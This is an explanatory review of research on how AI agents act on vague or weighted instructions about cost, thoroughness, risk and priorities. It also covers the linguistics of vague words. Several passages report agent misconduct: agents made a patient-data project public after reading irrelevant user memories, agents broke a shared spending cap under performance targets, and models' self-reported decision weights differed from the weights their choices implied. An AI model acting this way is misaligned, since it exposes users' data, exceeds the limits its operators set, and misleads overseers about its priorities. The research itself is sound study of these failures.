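In a second set of tests, the researchers changed conditions while the agent was working. They could ban a tool, change the user's preferences, remove some of the combined tools or change the costs. They announced the bans and the new preferences but not the new costs. After a change in costs, GPT-5 matched the cheapest sequence around 20 percentage points less often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost 40 points less often. In the hardest version of this test, GPT-5 matched it 34.9 per cent of the time.

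Some decline is expected, because the agent has to find the best plan again after each change, and a mistake in either plan counts as a failure. But banning a tool also forces the agent to replan, and it lowered the two models' match rates by only about 5 to 10 points, even though it changed the best plan more, on average, than new costs did. This suggests that the models had trouble detecting the new costs as well as replanning. Fares and hotel prices also change without notice, so an agent that checks them only at the start can book a trip that is no longer the cheapest.

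All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better on the same tasks.

*SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests both whether agents know how much computation their options require and whether they can find the option that requires the least. The agents choose settings for physics simulations, such as the spacing of the grid on which a program calculates the flow of a fluid, and must reach a required accuracy with as little computation as possible. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer, but halving the spacing can multiply the computation by four or eight. If researchers measured only success, an agent that always chose a grid twice as fine as necessary would get a perfect score while using four to eight times as much computation as it needed.

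The main results cover 11 simulators. Current frontier models given a single guess reached the required accuracy in 45 to 62 per cent of 2,643 tasks, and in 34 to 50 per cent of the tasks with the strictest accuracy requirement. With up to ten attempts, and feedback after each one on accuracy and the amount of computation used, they succeeded in 66 to 81 per cent of 2,304 tasks.

But they used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computing as a simple program that searches a list of about 20 settings. Ten attempts can use more computing than this search, probably because the amount per attempt varies greatly. A single run on a needlessly fine grid can use more than several coarse runs combined.

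Worked examples improved the success of first guesses by 17 to 29 per cent, but the models stuck too closely to the settings in the examples and did worse when they had several attempts.

Cao and colleagues suggest having the agent run the search program instead of relying on its own reasoning. An agent that can write code could also solve CostBench this way, because the benchmark's researchers calculated the correct answers with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network. Poor planning is therefore fairly easy to correct when the agent knows the costs and the user has fixed the quality, as both benchmarks assume. But a search program can't determine whether the user would accept a rougher simulation for a quarter of the price.

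### Giving up quality for a saving

An agent faces this kind of decision when it searches the web to answer a difficult question. Another search might find the answer, but it costs money. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues at Google (2025) limited how many searches an agent could run and how many pages it could open, then tested whether it did better when it could see how many of each it had left.

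Their Budget Tracker is a short text that the agent receives after every tool call. It lists the calls used and remaining for each tool and includes an instruction to make the best use of what is available. The agent also gets brief advice at the start on how to use its tools at different budget levels. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online.

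| Agent | Calls allowed per tool | Correct answers (%) | Cost per question (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3 | 5.2 |
| Without tracker | 30 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6 | 9.9 |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8 | 6.8 |

With the tracker and a limit of ten calls, the agent cost less and was slightly more accurate than without the tracker at either of the higher limits. But at the ten-call limit, it spent 31 per cent more with the tracker than without it. The agent seems to have followed the instruction in the text to use the budget, whereas a user who asks for something cheaply usually hopes that part of the budget will be left over.

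At a limit of ten calls, the tracker adds 1.6 cents to the cost of each question and produces 2.5 more correct answers per hundred questions, so each extra correct answer costs about 64 cents. The tracker is worth using if a correct answer is worth more than that to the user. The price is only approximate, because accuracy without the tracker varied by about 1.2 points between repeated runs at the highest limit. The benefit itself seems more certain, because the tracker raised average accuracy by between 1.0 and 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) and three sets of questions.

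Liu and colleagues at Google also built a more elaborate system, BATS, in which the agent takes its remaining budget into account when it plans searches and checks answers. Using BATS, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 18.7 per cent of the BrowseComp questions right when it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, and 24.6 per cent when it used the rest of its budget for further attempts and then chose the best answer.

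A user might reasonably call the first version cheap and the second thorough, but the designers chose between them without reference to anything the user said. *Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling* (Daruki, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system from Google that guides how an agent divides its resources between following one line of search and starting others. The system reaches higher accuracy with fewer tool calls and at lower cost. This improves the available trade-offs, but the user still has to choose among them.

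### "Thoroughly" and "carefully"

The Google experiments also used an instruction without figures to make the agent more thorough. Each time the agent proposed an answer, the researchers told it that it still had some budget and should look at different sources before concluding. They stopped once the agent had declined to use any tool five times in a row. The agent's accuracy improved and then levelled off without the tracker, but kept improving with it.

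So a request in words did make the agent more thorough, and the running count added to the effect. But this request was much stronger than a single "thoroughly" in the user's first message, because it arrived when the agent was about to stop and it named the tools to use.

In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) wrote more general instructions for agents that call software tools. The instructions come in opposite pairs, such as speed and thoroughness, thrift and generosity, or risk and caution. Each describes what the trait means for a tool's settings, so the agent doesn't have to work that out. The thoroughness instruction is to run every optional check, process the data as deeply as possible and allow plenty of time. The thrift instruction is to choose the cheapest service tier, the smallest machine and the fewest retries. The caution instruction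 is to check data strictly, make backups and keep a way to undo each change.

They used these instructions to study how Llama-3.3-70B chooses a setting. They averaged the model's internal activity just before the choice, once with an instruction such as the one for thrift and once with its opposite, and took the difference as a direction in that activity. When they replaced the instructions with remarks about a user's private life, for example that the user hates spending money, the remarks pushed the activity in the same direction. Pushing it the opposite way restored the right setting in 49 of 66 cases (74 per cent) where such remarks had led the model to a worse one.

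In this model, words about thrift, speed and risk therefore affect the part of the computation that determines the agent's actions. In the π0.5 robot policy, "slowly" registered but hardly changed the arm's speed. The comparison is loose because the researchers intervened directly in the model and studied only one model.

The study's main finding is that agents can respond to such preferences too readily. Dabas and colleagues wrote 105 scenarios in which an agent does a professional task and has a few stored memories about its user's private habits, which have nothing to do with the task. The eight models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi-K2.5, Qwen3.5-397B and Llama-3.3-70B. They changed between 38 and 83 per cent of the critical settings for the worse when the memories revealed a preference, compared with 5 to 12 per cent when the memories were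 neutral.

In a related test that used a real tool's description, an agent had to create a software project for handling patient data. Without memories, it made the project private. When its memories mentioned that the user never locks his front door and doesn't bother with privacy settings, it made the project public.

These rates show how far agents can go wrong but not how often they do in ordinary use, because the researchers revised each scenario up to four times to produce as much of this effect as possible in GPT-5.2. Some of the memories also shared words with the settings, so a remark about "economy" in travel might lead an agent to choose an "economy" option elsewhere. When Dabas and colleagues swapped in memories from other scenarios to remove this overlap, 85 per cent of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41 per cent for GPT-5.4.

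Even so, the results suggest a risk in asking an agent to do things cheaply. The settings in the thrift scenarios include both the service tier and the number of times a tool retries after an error. A user who asks for a cheap booking wants a low fare, and probably doesn't want the agent to give up after one failed attempt to confirm it. The experiment used stored memories rather than direct requests, so it doesn't show how often an agent would apply a word like "cheap" in a request to settings the user didn't have in mind.

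The researchers also told GPT-5.4 to judge whether each memory was relevant and ignore those that weren't. This reduced the share of critical settings it changed for the worse from 50 to 33 per cent, compared with 7 per cent when the memories were neutral. The instruction was clear and specific, but it removed only about two-fifths of the increase over the neutral rate.

None of these studies gives an agent only the word "cheaply" or "carefully" and measures what changes. Their results on cost depend on price lists, budgets or accuracy requirements, and their instructions for thrift and caution specify what to do. The studies also don't include any model released since mid-2026.

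CostBench comes closest to testing vague words about money, in the step where the agent works out what the user wants. The researchers had GPT-4o rephrase preferences in ordinary language. A wish for luxury, for example, might become a remark that money is no concern. The agent then had to match the request to fixed categories, such as luxury, business, standard or budget class for transport. GPT-5 returned the correct final choice in 92.1 per cent of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 94.5 per cent, so both evidently understood most of the descriptions. But each request had one right answer, so the agents didn't have to decide how much worse a hotel to accept for a given saving.

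A test of "carefully" would have to measure both harm and task completion. Suppose an agent has to delete outdated files from a shared folder, once with the word "carefully" in its instruction and once without. We would need to count both the current files it deletes and the outdated files it leaves behind, because an agent that deletes nothing would look careful on the first count alone.

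## Can a user set weights and priorities in words?

A user can state the weight for a trade-off, such as £20 for each hour saved, rather than leave it to the agent's judgement. If the agent still pays more than that, vague wording can't be the reason. To check whether an agent has adopted a stated weight, someone has to work out the weight its choices imply and compare the two.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for language models that make medical diagnoses. A model that diagnoses an illness more readily misses fewer patients who are ill but raises more false alarms.

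### Recovering a weight from decisions

Suppose a user says that a missed illness is five times as bad as a false alarm. Let p be the probability that the patient is ill, and let a false alarm have a loss of 1. Diagnosing the illness has an expected loss of 1 − p, because it is a mistake only if the patient is healthy. Ruling the illness out has an expected loss of 5p. The agent should therefore diagnose the illness when 5p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/6 (about 0.17).

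If a missed illness is R times as bad as a false alarm, the agent should diagnose illness when the probability of illness, p, is above 1/(1 + R). The formula also converts a threshold into a weight. If a user asks for R = 5 but the agent diagnoses only when p is above 0.30, the agent is behaving as if R were 0.70/0.30 = 2.33.

The decisions alone don't show what weight an agent uses. An agent may rule out an illness because it thinks the illness is unlikely, or because it doesn't give much weight to missing it. At R = 5, ruling out the illness is right if the agent puts its probability at 0.10 but wrong at 0.25. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked each model separately for the probability that a patient was ill and for a decision about the same patient.

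Real decisions don't switch abruptly at a threshold, so the researchers fitted a standard economic model of choice, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to minus its expected cost. Suppose a false alarm costs 3 and a missed illness costs 7. At p = 0.30, both options have an expected cost of 2.1, so the agent is equally likely to choose either. At p = 0.50, diagnosing costs 1.5 and ruling out costs 3.5, so the agent diagnoses with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88 per cent. The fit finds the costs that make the observed decisions most probable. Costs of 30 and 70 would describe a more consistent agent with the same weight, because the weight depends only on the ratio of the costs.

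The models could also defer the decision, which adds a third penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness and 0.5 for a deferral, the agent should rule the illness out when its probability p is below 0.10, diagnose it when p is above 0.50, and defer in between. The fit then gives the penalties for a missed illness and for a deferral, each as a ratio to the penalty for a false alarm.

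Yamin and colleagues then added a set of costs to the prompt, collected new decisions and fitted the ratios again. They measured how far each ratio had moved from its original value towards the stated value, using logarithms so that going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 2 to 4. If an agent starts at 1, the user asks for 5, and the agent ends up at 2.33, it has moved log 2.33/log 5 = 0.53, or about 53 per cent of the way. A negative result means the agent moved away from the stated value, and a result above 1 means it overshot. The researchers counted anything between 80 and 120 per cent as on target, which in this example covers ratios from about 3.6 to 6.9.

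### How closely models adopted the stated costs

The study covered four medical problems: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. It used GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all from 2025. The prompt listed the loss for each kind of error and for deferring next to the question about the patient, so the models didn't have to interpret a vague word or remember an instruction from earlier in a task.

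The implied ratios usually moved in the right direction, but by very uneven amounts. GPT-5 with high reasoning was on target most often, although its ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5 per cent of settings. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's ratios moved the wrong way in 25 per cent of settings and were the most likely of the four to move too little. DeepSeek-R1's ratios moved the wrong way most often, and Llama 4 Scout's were the most likely to move too far.

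Doing the opposite of what an instruction asks is worse than ignoring it. For example, a hospital might tell an agent to treat missed illnesses as more serious than it does now, and the agent would then miss more of them. Agents made this kind of error more often with the ratio of missed illnesses to false alarms than with the ratio for deferrals.

Asking a model which weights it uses may not reveal such errors. Yamin and colleagues also asked models for their weights, both for each problem in general and for particular patients. Combined with the model's own probabilities, the reported weights predicted between 24 and 60 per cent of its decisions, depending on the model and the question, while random guessing among the three options would get about 33 per cent right. The models generally reported giving missed illnesses much more weight, relative to false alarms, than their decisions implied.

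The fitted costs predicted between 61 and 82 per cent of the decisions, but this comparison favours them because the researchers estimated them from the same decisions. Some of the decisions were also easy to predict, because several models almost always deferred when the prompt gave no costs or probabilities, and a very low cost of deferral reproduces that. Still, the self-reports did badly even compared with random guessing, so a user couldn't rely on them to check an agent's priorities.

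### Wrong weights or erratic decisions?

A model can fail to apply the stated weight because it uses a different one. It could also fail because the penalties in the prompt change its estimate of how likely the illness is, or because its decisions don't follow any stable weight.

To separate these explanations, Yamin and colleagues made two forecasts of how much the total cost of errors would fall under each set of stated costs. The first assumed that the model kept its original probabilities but fully adopted the stated costs. Its correlation with the actual fall was 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The second forecast replaced the stated costs with the costs implied by the model's decisions after the prompt, and the correlation rose to 0.91.

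Both forecasts used the same probabilities, so the improvement came from using the costs that the models had actually adopted. The first forecast accounts for 31 per cent of the variation and the second for 83 per cent (the squared correlations). If the prompt had mainly made the decisions erratic, no set of costs would have predicted the results so well. The main fault therefore seems to be that the models adopted the weights imperfectly.

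The second forecast has an unfair advantage because its costs come from the same decisions whose results it predicts, so some improvement would be expected even if the explanation were wrong. The stated costs may also have affected the models' probabilities. When the researchers included the costs in the question about probability, Llama's answers typically shifted by 0.22, compared with 0.10 when they repeated the original question. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the figures were 0.11 and 0.09. The weights were broadly similar overall when calculated with the shifted probabilities, but Llama's changed the most, so the explanation is better supported for GPT-5.

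Giving a model better information also changed how it weighed the costs. When the prompt included the true probability of illness, a single pair of cost ratios for each problem predicted 99.2 per cent of the decisions of GPT-5 with high reasoning, up from 74.6 per cent. But the ratios had changed, and the models acted as if deferring carried a larger penalty than before. A forecast that corrected the probabilities and left the costs unchanged had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefit. Allowing the costs to change raised the correlation to 0.75. A user who adds a fact to a prompt may therefore change the trade-off without meaning to.

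None of the decision prompts gave a model both the probability and the stated costs. A model given both would only have to compare numbers such as 5p and 1 − p. Testing this could show whether the models fail to adopt a weight, or adopt it but fail to apply it to probabilities they have to estimate themselves.

### "Slightly" and "much"

People ask for "slightly" or "much" more of something more often than they give a ratio. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, tested such requests by having language models rewrite texts. For example, a model might be asked to make a text much harder to read, slightly less formal and longer. They used formulas to score each text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length on scales from 0 to 1.

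The scores place the original text, the requested text and the model's text at three points in a four-dimensional space. *Steering error* is the straight-line distance between the requested text and the model's. Chang and colleagues split this error into a part along the line from the original to the request and a part at right angles to that line. The first part, divided by the length of the requested change, is *miscalibration*, which measures how far the model changed the text too much or too little. The second part, divided by the length of the actual change, measures *side effects*.

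Suppose a text scores 0.3 for both difficulty and formality, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with no change in formality. The model produces a text that scores 0.6 on both. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, because the model made three-quarters of the requested change. The measure of side effects is 0.3/√(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.71, because formality rose as much as difficulty did.

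The main test had 2,048 requests, each to change three of the four attributes. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for a baseline that picked a random level for each attribute. For scale, changing three attributes by 0.4 each covers a distance of 0.69. Some of the error could come from the words, since "slightly" and "much" don't specify exact amounts. Chang and colleagues reduced this problem by grouping the scores into the broad ranges that the words stood for.

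Larger models were better at changing the text by the right amount. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.455 for one with 70 billion. Side effects hardly improved, and the best median side-effect score for any model was 0.718, about the same as in the example above.

The name "side effects" is slightly misleading, because the measure also counts changing the requested attributes in the wrong proportions, which is closer to getting a weight wrong. If a user asks for equal increases in difficulty and formality and the model raises only formality, the measure is again 0.71, even though the model changed nothing the user hadn't mentioned.

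A simpler test did isolate unwanted changes. Chang and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to change only a text's difficulty, and when it made texts harder to read, it also made them more formal. The two often go together in ordinary writing, but the difficulty formula uses the length of words and sentences, while the formality formula uses the mix of parts of speech. The model also did worse when the user wanted the two attributes to move in opposite directions (median error 0.535) than when the user wanted them to move together (0.404).

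The side effects remained severe with more detailed prompts, including ones that told the model not to change anything else. But the model could produce better texts. When Chang and colleagues kept the best of four attempts from the small Llama model, the median error was 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt.

After the small model was trained by reinforcement learning to reduce steering error, using only difficulty and formality, its mean error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. Before training, the model copied the original text unchanged in 13.2 per cent of cases, which avoids side effects.

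An agent could make the same kind of error whenever two things usually go together. Cheap flights tend to leave at inconvenient times, so an agent asked for a lower price might book a 5 a.m. flight even when one at noon costs the same. However, rewriting a text is different from giving up comfort for money, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Asking for more or less risk

Economists measure attitudes to risk by offering people a choice between a certain amount and a gamble. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, offered Llama-3.3-70B either 50 tokens for certain or a 50 per cent chance of n tokens. The two options are worth the same on average when n = 100. Without further instructions, the model switched to the gamble at about n = 125, so it took the risk only when the gamble was worth about 12.5 tokens more on average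 than the certain amount.

The researchers then told the model to act as a person with a given attitude to risk. "Barely risky" had no effect, but "slightly risky" made it start gambling at n = 20 to 25. Those gambles pay at most 25 tokens, which is always worse than a certain 50, so no attitude to risk can justify them, however much weight it puts on winning big.

Fan and colleagues compared these prompts with direct changes to the model's internal activity. One method used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits this activity into many features, most of which are inactive at any one time and some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Turning up two risk-related features made the model begin to switch at around 75 tokens, and turning them up further lowered this to between 65 and 70. Another method trained a linear probe to distinguish risky from safe choices, then pushed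 the activity along the direction the probe found. By adjusting the strength of the push, the researchers could set the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2 tokens.

Other kinds of prompt had different effects. Fan and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt and varied the share that chose the gamble from none to all, but the switching point stayed between 97 and 101 tokens. Perhaps the reasoning in the examples led the model to compare averages, which makes 100 the natural place to switch. Asking the model to reason step by step, without examples, made it more cautious and moved the switching point to about 140.

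But in another game, worked examples did shift the model's behavior gradually. One player proposes how to share 100 tokens, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. As the mix of examples changed, the smallest offer the model would accept moved between roughly 10 and 40 tokens. Whether a prompt can produce an intermediate preference therefore depends on the preference and on the kind of prompt.

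In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) told the model Gemma-2-9B to be 10, 20 or 30 per cent more risk-averse than usual, and so on, then had it choose between a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index and US government bonds. The probability that it would choose the bonds changed in abrupt jumps. The same happened with GPT-5.5, even with smaller steps. When the researchers instead turned up an internal feature for risk aversion in Gemma, the probability changed smoothly.

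The jumps are weaker evidence than they look, because an agent with a definite attitude to risk should switch abruptly between two fixed options once it becomes cautious enough. "10 per cent more risk-averse" also has no standard meaning, so there is no correct response to compare the agent's with. Fan and colleagues' experiment is more informative because they varied the reward and could see where the switching point moved.

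Chen and colleagues' second experiment is harder to explain away. The model chose between a project worth $12 million and one worth $7 million, and the prompt said that both carried exactly the same risk, so risk aversion shouldn't have affected the choice. But when the instruction to be more risk-averse became strong enough, the model chose the $7 million project. It never did so when the researchers turned up the internal feature instead.

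Chen and colleagues also measured which concepts became more or less active inside the model. In the choice between shares and bonds, the instruction raised activity for risk aversion the most, but the largest unintended change was about half as big. In the choice between projects, activity for capital budgeting fell. The instructions changed the preference they were meant to change but also affected other things, much as a request for harder text also made it more formal.

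Most users can't change a model's internal activity, so they can't use this instead of a prompt. But the comparison shows that Llama and Gemma can behave in intermediate ways that a simple instruction often fails to produce.

### Saying what comes first

A user who can't put a number on a trade-off may still know which goal matters more. A ranking is also easier for researchers to check than a weight. For example, *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) uses the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B to predict which of two conflicting values will prevail, but its measurements aren't calibrated to show by how much.

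Agents sometimes infer a ranking that the user didn't state. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol shop for products such as laptops on a simulated website. The request included two preferences, such as low weight and long battery life, but didn't rank them. The researchers ran 50 trials with each order of the two preferences and changed nothing else. Of the products it had inspected, the agent bought the one that was best on the first-mentioned preference in 45 trials with one order and 41 with the other. It also explained that the user wanted to prioritise whichever preference came first.

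This is a problem for anyone who wants a balance, because one preference has to be stated first. It may not help users who want a priority order either, because the experiment doesn't show that the agent was following one. An agent that merely treated lightness as very important would also buy the lightest laptop. One could test for a strict priority by offering a laptop that is ten grams heavier but lasts five hours longer. An agent with a strict priority for lightness would reject it, but an agent trading weight against battery life at almost any reasonable rate would choose it.

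*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) estimated how agents rank more general values, using 4,335 tasks in which two values conflict. For each task, psychologists checked two reference solutions, one for each value, and a language model scored how closely the agent's actions followed each value. The researchers then gave each value a strength θ, chosen so that the agent favors value v over value u with probability θᵥ/(θᵥ + θᵤ). If loyalty has a strength of 3 and authority a strength of 1, the agent favors loyalty in three conflicts out of four. An agent with a strict priority order would favor loyalty in all of them, so a ranking estimated this way doesn't show that an agent has a strict priority order.

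The 14 models had similar rankings. On one list of everyday values, privacy was among the bottom two for every model, so a user who wants privacy to come first is asking for something the agents don't do by default. Dong and colleagues report that written guidance added to the agent as a "skill" shifted its values more than changing the software that connects the model to its tools. But a shift in a value's average strength doesn't mean the agent will follow that value in every case.

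### From one decision to a long task

Most of these experiments test a single response to a prompt that includes the instruction, everything the model needs, and clear options. Researchers can estimate a weight because they know what the model was choosing between. If the model departs from the stated costs even when they are right next to the question, a long conversation or missing information can't explain the failure.

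Success on such a test is weaker evidence of how an agent will behave on a long task. Dong and colleagues gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out, and found that a model's priorities differed strikingly between the two formats. An agent that correctly ranks privacy and convenience when asked may still choose differently when it has files to share.

In a long task, an agent also has to find its own options. The shopping website had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results for each request, and only one product was best on both preferences. GPT-5.6 Sol bought that product in 90 per cent of runs when the site was neutral. When the site used commercial tactics such as sponsored placement, the model never bought it in 50 runs and always stopped on the first page. An agent that weighted the user's preferences exactly right would still have made a poor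 choice from that page. It would also have faced a trade-off between a product's weight and its battery life that a longer search would have removed.

Different kinds of request also become harder to follow at different rates as a task gets longer. If an hour is worth £20, an agent can apply that rate to each leg of a journey separately, and the best choices for the legs add up to the best journey as long as one choice doesn't restrict the next. With a limit on total spending, the agent can't treat the legs separately, because whether it can spend £50 on the third leg depends on what it spent on the first two.

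*EAIR* (2026) shows how agents can break such a limit without taking any step that looks wrong. In its simulated company, agents handled five customer contacts over a quarter. They could each approve payments of up to $20, but the total for the quarter couldn't exceed $40, so three payments of $20 would break the cap. Performance targets put the agents under mild or strong pressure. Across ten models, the total exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs. In 47 of those runs, several agents had made payments that were each within their individual limits.

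In 68.8 per cent of the 48 runs, the agent that took the total over $40 could already see the previous total. But only 12.5 per cent of the 48 agents that went over $40 had searched the policy, and only one explicitly acknowledged the cap. Most seem to have overlooked the limit, or at least not considered it, so there is little sign that they weighed it against the target and decided to break it. Average spending was $62.83 under mild pressure and $71.96 under strong pressure. There was no condition without pressure, so it isn't clear how much of the overspending the targets caused.

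*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) focuses on agents that understand a constraint and deliberately violate it to improve a performance measure. Reminding an agent of the limit before each payment could help if it has overlooked the limit, but might do nothing if it has decided the target is more important.

A spending cap is a hard constraint, so neither benchmark directly tests whether an agent keeps to a ranking under pressure. To test that, researchers could tell an agent that accuracy comes before speed, then give it a target that rewards only speed. They would have to vary how much accuracy the agent loses for each gain in speed. If the agent refuses small losses of accuracy as firmly as large ones, it is following the priority order. If it accepts the small ones, it is treating the order as a weight, and it may accept many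 such losses over a long task.

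## What do words such as "carefully" leave undecided?

Even an agent that reliably acts on "carefully" must still decide which actions count as careful. TempoBridge's readout classified the word as slow just under 60% of the time. The right figure isn't obvious, because a speaker may not have thought about which kind of care she wants.

### Five ways to disagree about an instruction

Suppose someone tells two robots to "carefully put the wine glasses in the cupboard". One halves its speed. The other keeps its usual speed, but holds the stems lightly and checks that the shelf is clear before letting go. They have interpreted "carefully" differently. According to the article on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, words such as "good" and "intelligent" leave open which qualities matter and how to combine them. "Carefully" is similar, so it involves a small trade-off between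 kinds of care. For example, a robot that moves more slowly but grips harder is more careful in one respect and less careful in another.

"Slowly" concerns only one dimension, speed, but it doesn't specify an amount. If cars usually do 50 kilometres an hour on a road, one car told to "drive slowly past the school" might slow to 30 and another to 10. The encyclopedia treats "tall" as meaning "taller than t", where t has no fixed value. In its example, t follows a bell curve centred on 180 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5. A man of 185 centimetres then counts as tall with a probability of 84 per cent, and a man of 175 with a probability of 16 per cent. The probability rises gradually with height, so "tall" doesn't suddenly begin to apply at any point.

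Agents can also differ over what is normal. Asked to "book a cheap hotel in Zurich", one agent might compare prices across the city and choose a room at £140, which is low for Zurich. Another might look at the user's past trips, find that she usually pays £70, and book a bed in a hostel.

When an instruction has several steps, the adverb may apply to all of them or only to some. "Quickly pick up the bowl and place it on the shelf" might mean hurrying throughout, or grabbing the bowl quickly and then placing it at an ordinary pace. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each stage its own adverb. Word order helps only a little. *Adverbs*, a draft textbook chapter by Morzycki (2013), discusses the sentence "Happily, Floyd would happily play the tuba happily", which means that it is fortunate that Floyd would be glad to play in a happy way. Similarly, "foolishly, the senator has been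 talking to reporters" means that the decision to talk was foolish, while "the senator has been talking foolishly" means that the manner was. An agent told to "carefully delete the old files" could likewise take care in deciding whether to delete each file, or in how it deletes them, for instance by making a backup first.

The last disagreement appears only when the qualifier conflicts with the task. Suppose a robot is told to "gently wipe the stain off the vase", but gentle wiping doesn't remove it. A robot that treats gentleness as a hard constraint will leave the stain, while one that weighs gentleness against a clean vase may press harder. Both behave identically when stains come off easily, so an owner may not learn which interpretation her robot uses until it presses hard on something valuable.

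Even if each of these five questions has only two possible answers, an instruction has 2⁵ = 32 readings. Many of these readings lead to the same behaviour on any given day, which is one reason people rarely notice how much they have left open.

### Why the standard has to come from context

Linguists have studied this gap mainly in adjectives. Their work applies fairly well to manner adverbs such as "slowly", since these usually derive from adjectives that come in degrees.

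Kennedy's *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics* describes, as one of the main analyses, the view that "tall" relates a person to a degree d, where the person's height has to be at least d. In "six feet tall", "six feet" supplies d. In "taller than Lee", Lee's height supplies the standard. "Kim is tall" doesn't include a standard, so listeners have to get it from the context. The same is true of instructions. "At 20 centimetres per second" and "slower than last time" both give the robot a speed to measure against, but "slowly" alone does not.

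Context often supplies the standard. If two people in a police line-up are 1.75 and 1.5 metres tall, a witness can call the first "the tall one", even if 1.75 metres isn't especially tall for a man. Likewise, "take the cheap flight" is clear when the only flights to Lisbon cost £120 and £300, whatever people usually pay.

But if the heights were 1.75 and 1.745 metres, the witness could say "the taller one" but not "the tall one". Several theories that Kennedy reviews explain this by requiring the bare word to pick out a degree that stands out or is significantly above average, whereas any difference is enough for the comparative. Lee and colleagues' measure of compliance accepts any reduction in speed, so it tests for "slower" rather than "slowly".

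Some words, unlike "long" or "tall", have a built-in standard. "Dry", "empty" and "straight" require the maximum degree, while "wet" and "bent" require only a little. One sign of this is that "completely dry" sounds natural and "completely long" does not. Another is that if one rod is more bent than another, it must be bent, whereas a person can be taller than another without being tall. A user who says "keep the floor dry" therefore gives a robot a standard it can apply in any kitchen, while "carry the bucket slowly" requires it to know what is normal there. People use these words loosely, however, and Kennedy notes that "straight" in practice often means something like "close to straight". These words also express less of a trade-off, since "keep the floor dry" doesn't indicate how much time the user would give up to prevent a few drops.

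### Asking why the speaker chose these words

People fill such gaps by asking why the speaker said this and not something else. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). Listeners assume a speaker is cooperating and will say as much as the purpose of the conversation requires, so they can draw conclusions from what the speaker leaves out. If Alice says she ate some of the cookies, Bob concludes she didn't eat all of them, because otherwise she would have said "all".

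The rational speech act model turns this reasoning into a calculation. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) sets it out in three steps. Suppose, for example, that a user wants either ordinary care or extreme care, and the agent considers the two equally likely. The user can say "carefully", which is true in both cases, or "as carefully as you possibly can", which is true only if she wants extreme care.

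The model begins with a literal listener, which considers only what the words mean. This listener gives each case a probability of ½ when it hears "carefully", and gives extreme care a probability of 1 when it hears the longer phrase.

The next step models a speaker who chooses among phrases according to how well the literal listener would understand them. The probability of a phrase is proportional to the literal listener's probability for the true case, raised to a power β that measures how consistently the speaker picks the better phrase. In an example with β = 1, a user who wants ordinary care always says "carefully", because it is her only true phrase. A user who wants extreme care gives "carefully" a weight of ½ and the other phrase a weight of 1, so she says "carefully" one time in three.

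Finally, a pragmatic listener infers what the user wants from the phrase she chose. She says "carefully" with probability 1 if she wants ordinary care and ⅓ if she wants extreme care. The two cases were equally likely beforehand, so the probability of ordinary care is now 1/(1 + ⅓) = 75 per cent. With a more consistent speaker, at β = 3, it is 90 per cent. The literal meaning of "carefully" hasn't changed, but the agent has learned something from the user not choosing the other phrase.

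The same kind of inference can reveal what a user cares about beyond the current task. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried et al., 2022) gives the example of a customer who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also expensive. Her choice alone suggests she might like expensive flights. But she said "JetBlue" and not "the expensive flight", so she probably cared about the airline and may still prefer to pay less when she can.

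To test this, the researchers paired people online and gave one of each pair preferences over eight features of flights, such as airline, price and number of stops. Over several rounds, that person told the other which of three flights to book. Three models inferred the preferences from these messages, and the researchers measured how often each model could then pick the first person's favourite from new sets of three flights. The model that used only which flight a message picked out was right 52.8 per cent of the time. The model that used only what the wording revealed about preferences was right 57.8 per cent of the time, and the one that gave equal weight to both was right 59.1 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and knowing three of the eight preferences exactly, with nothing about the rest, would give 60.2 per cent.

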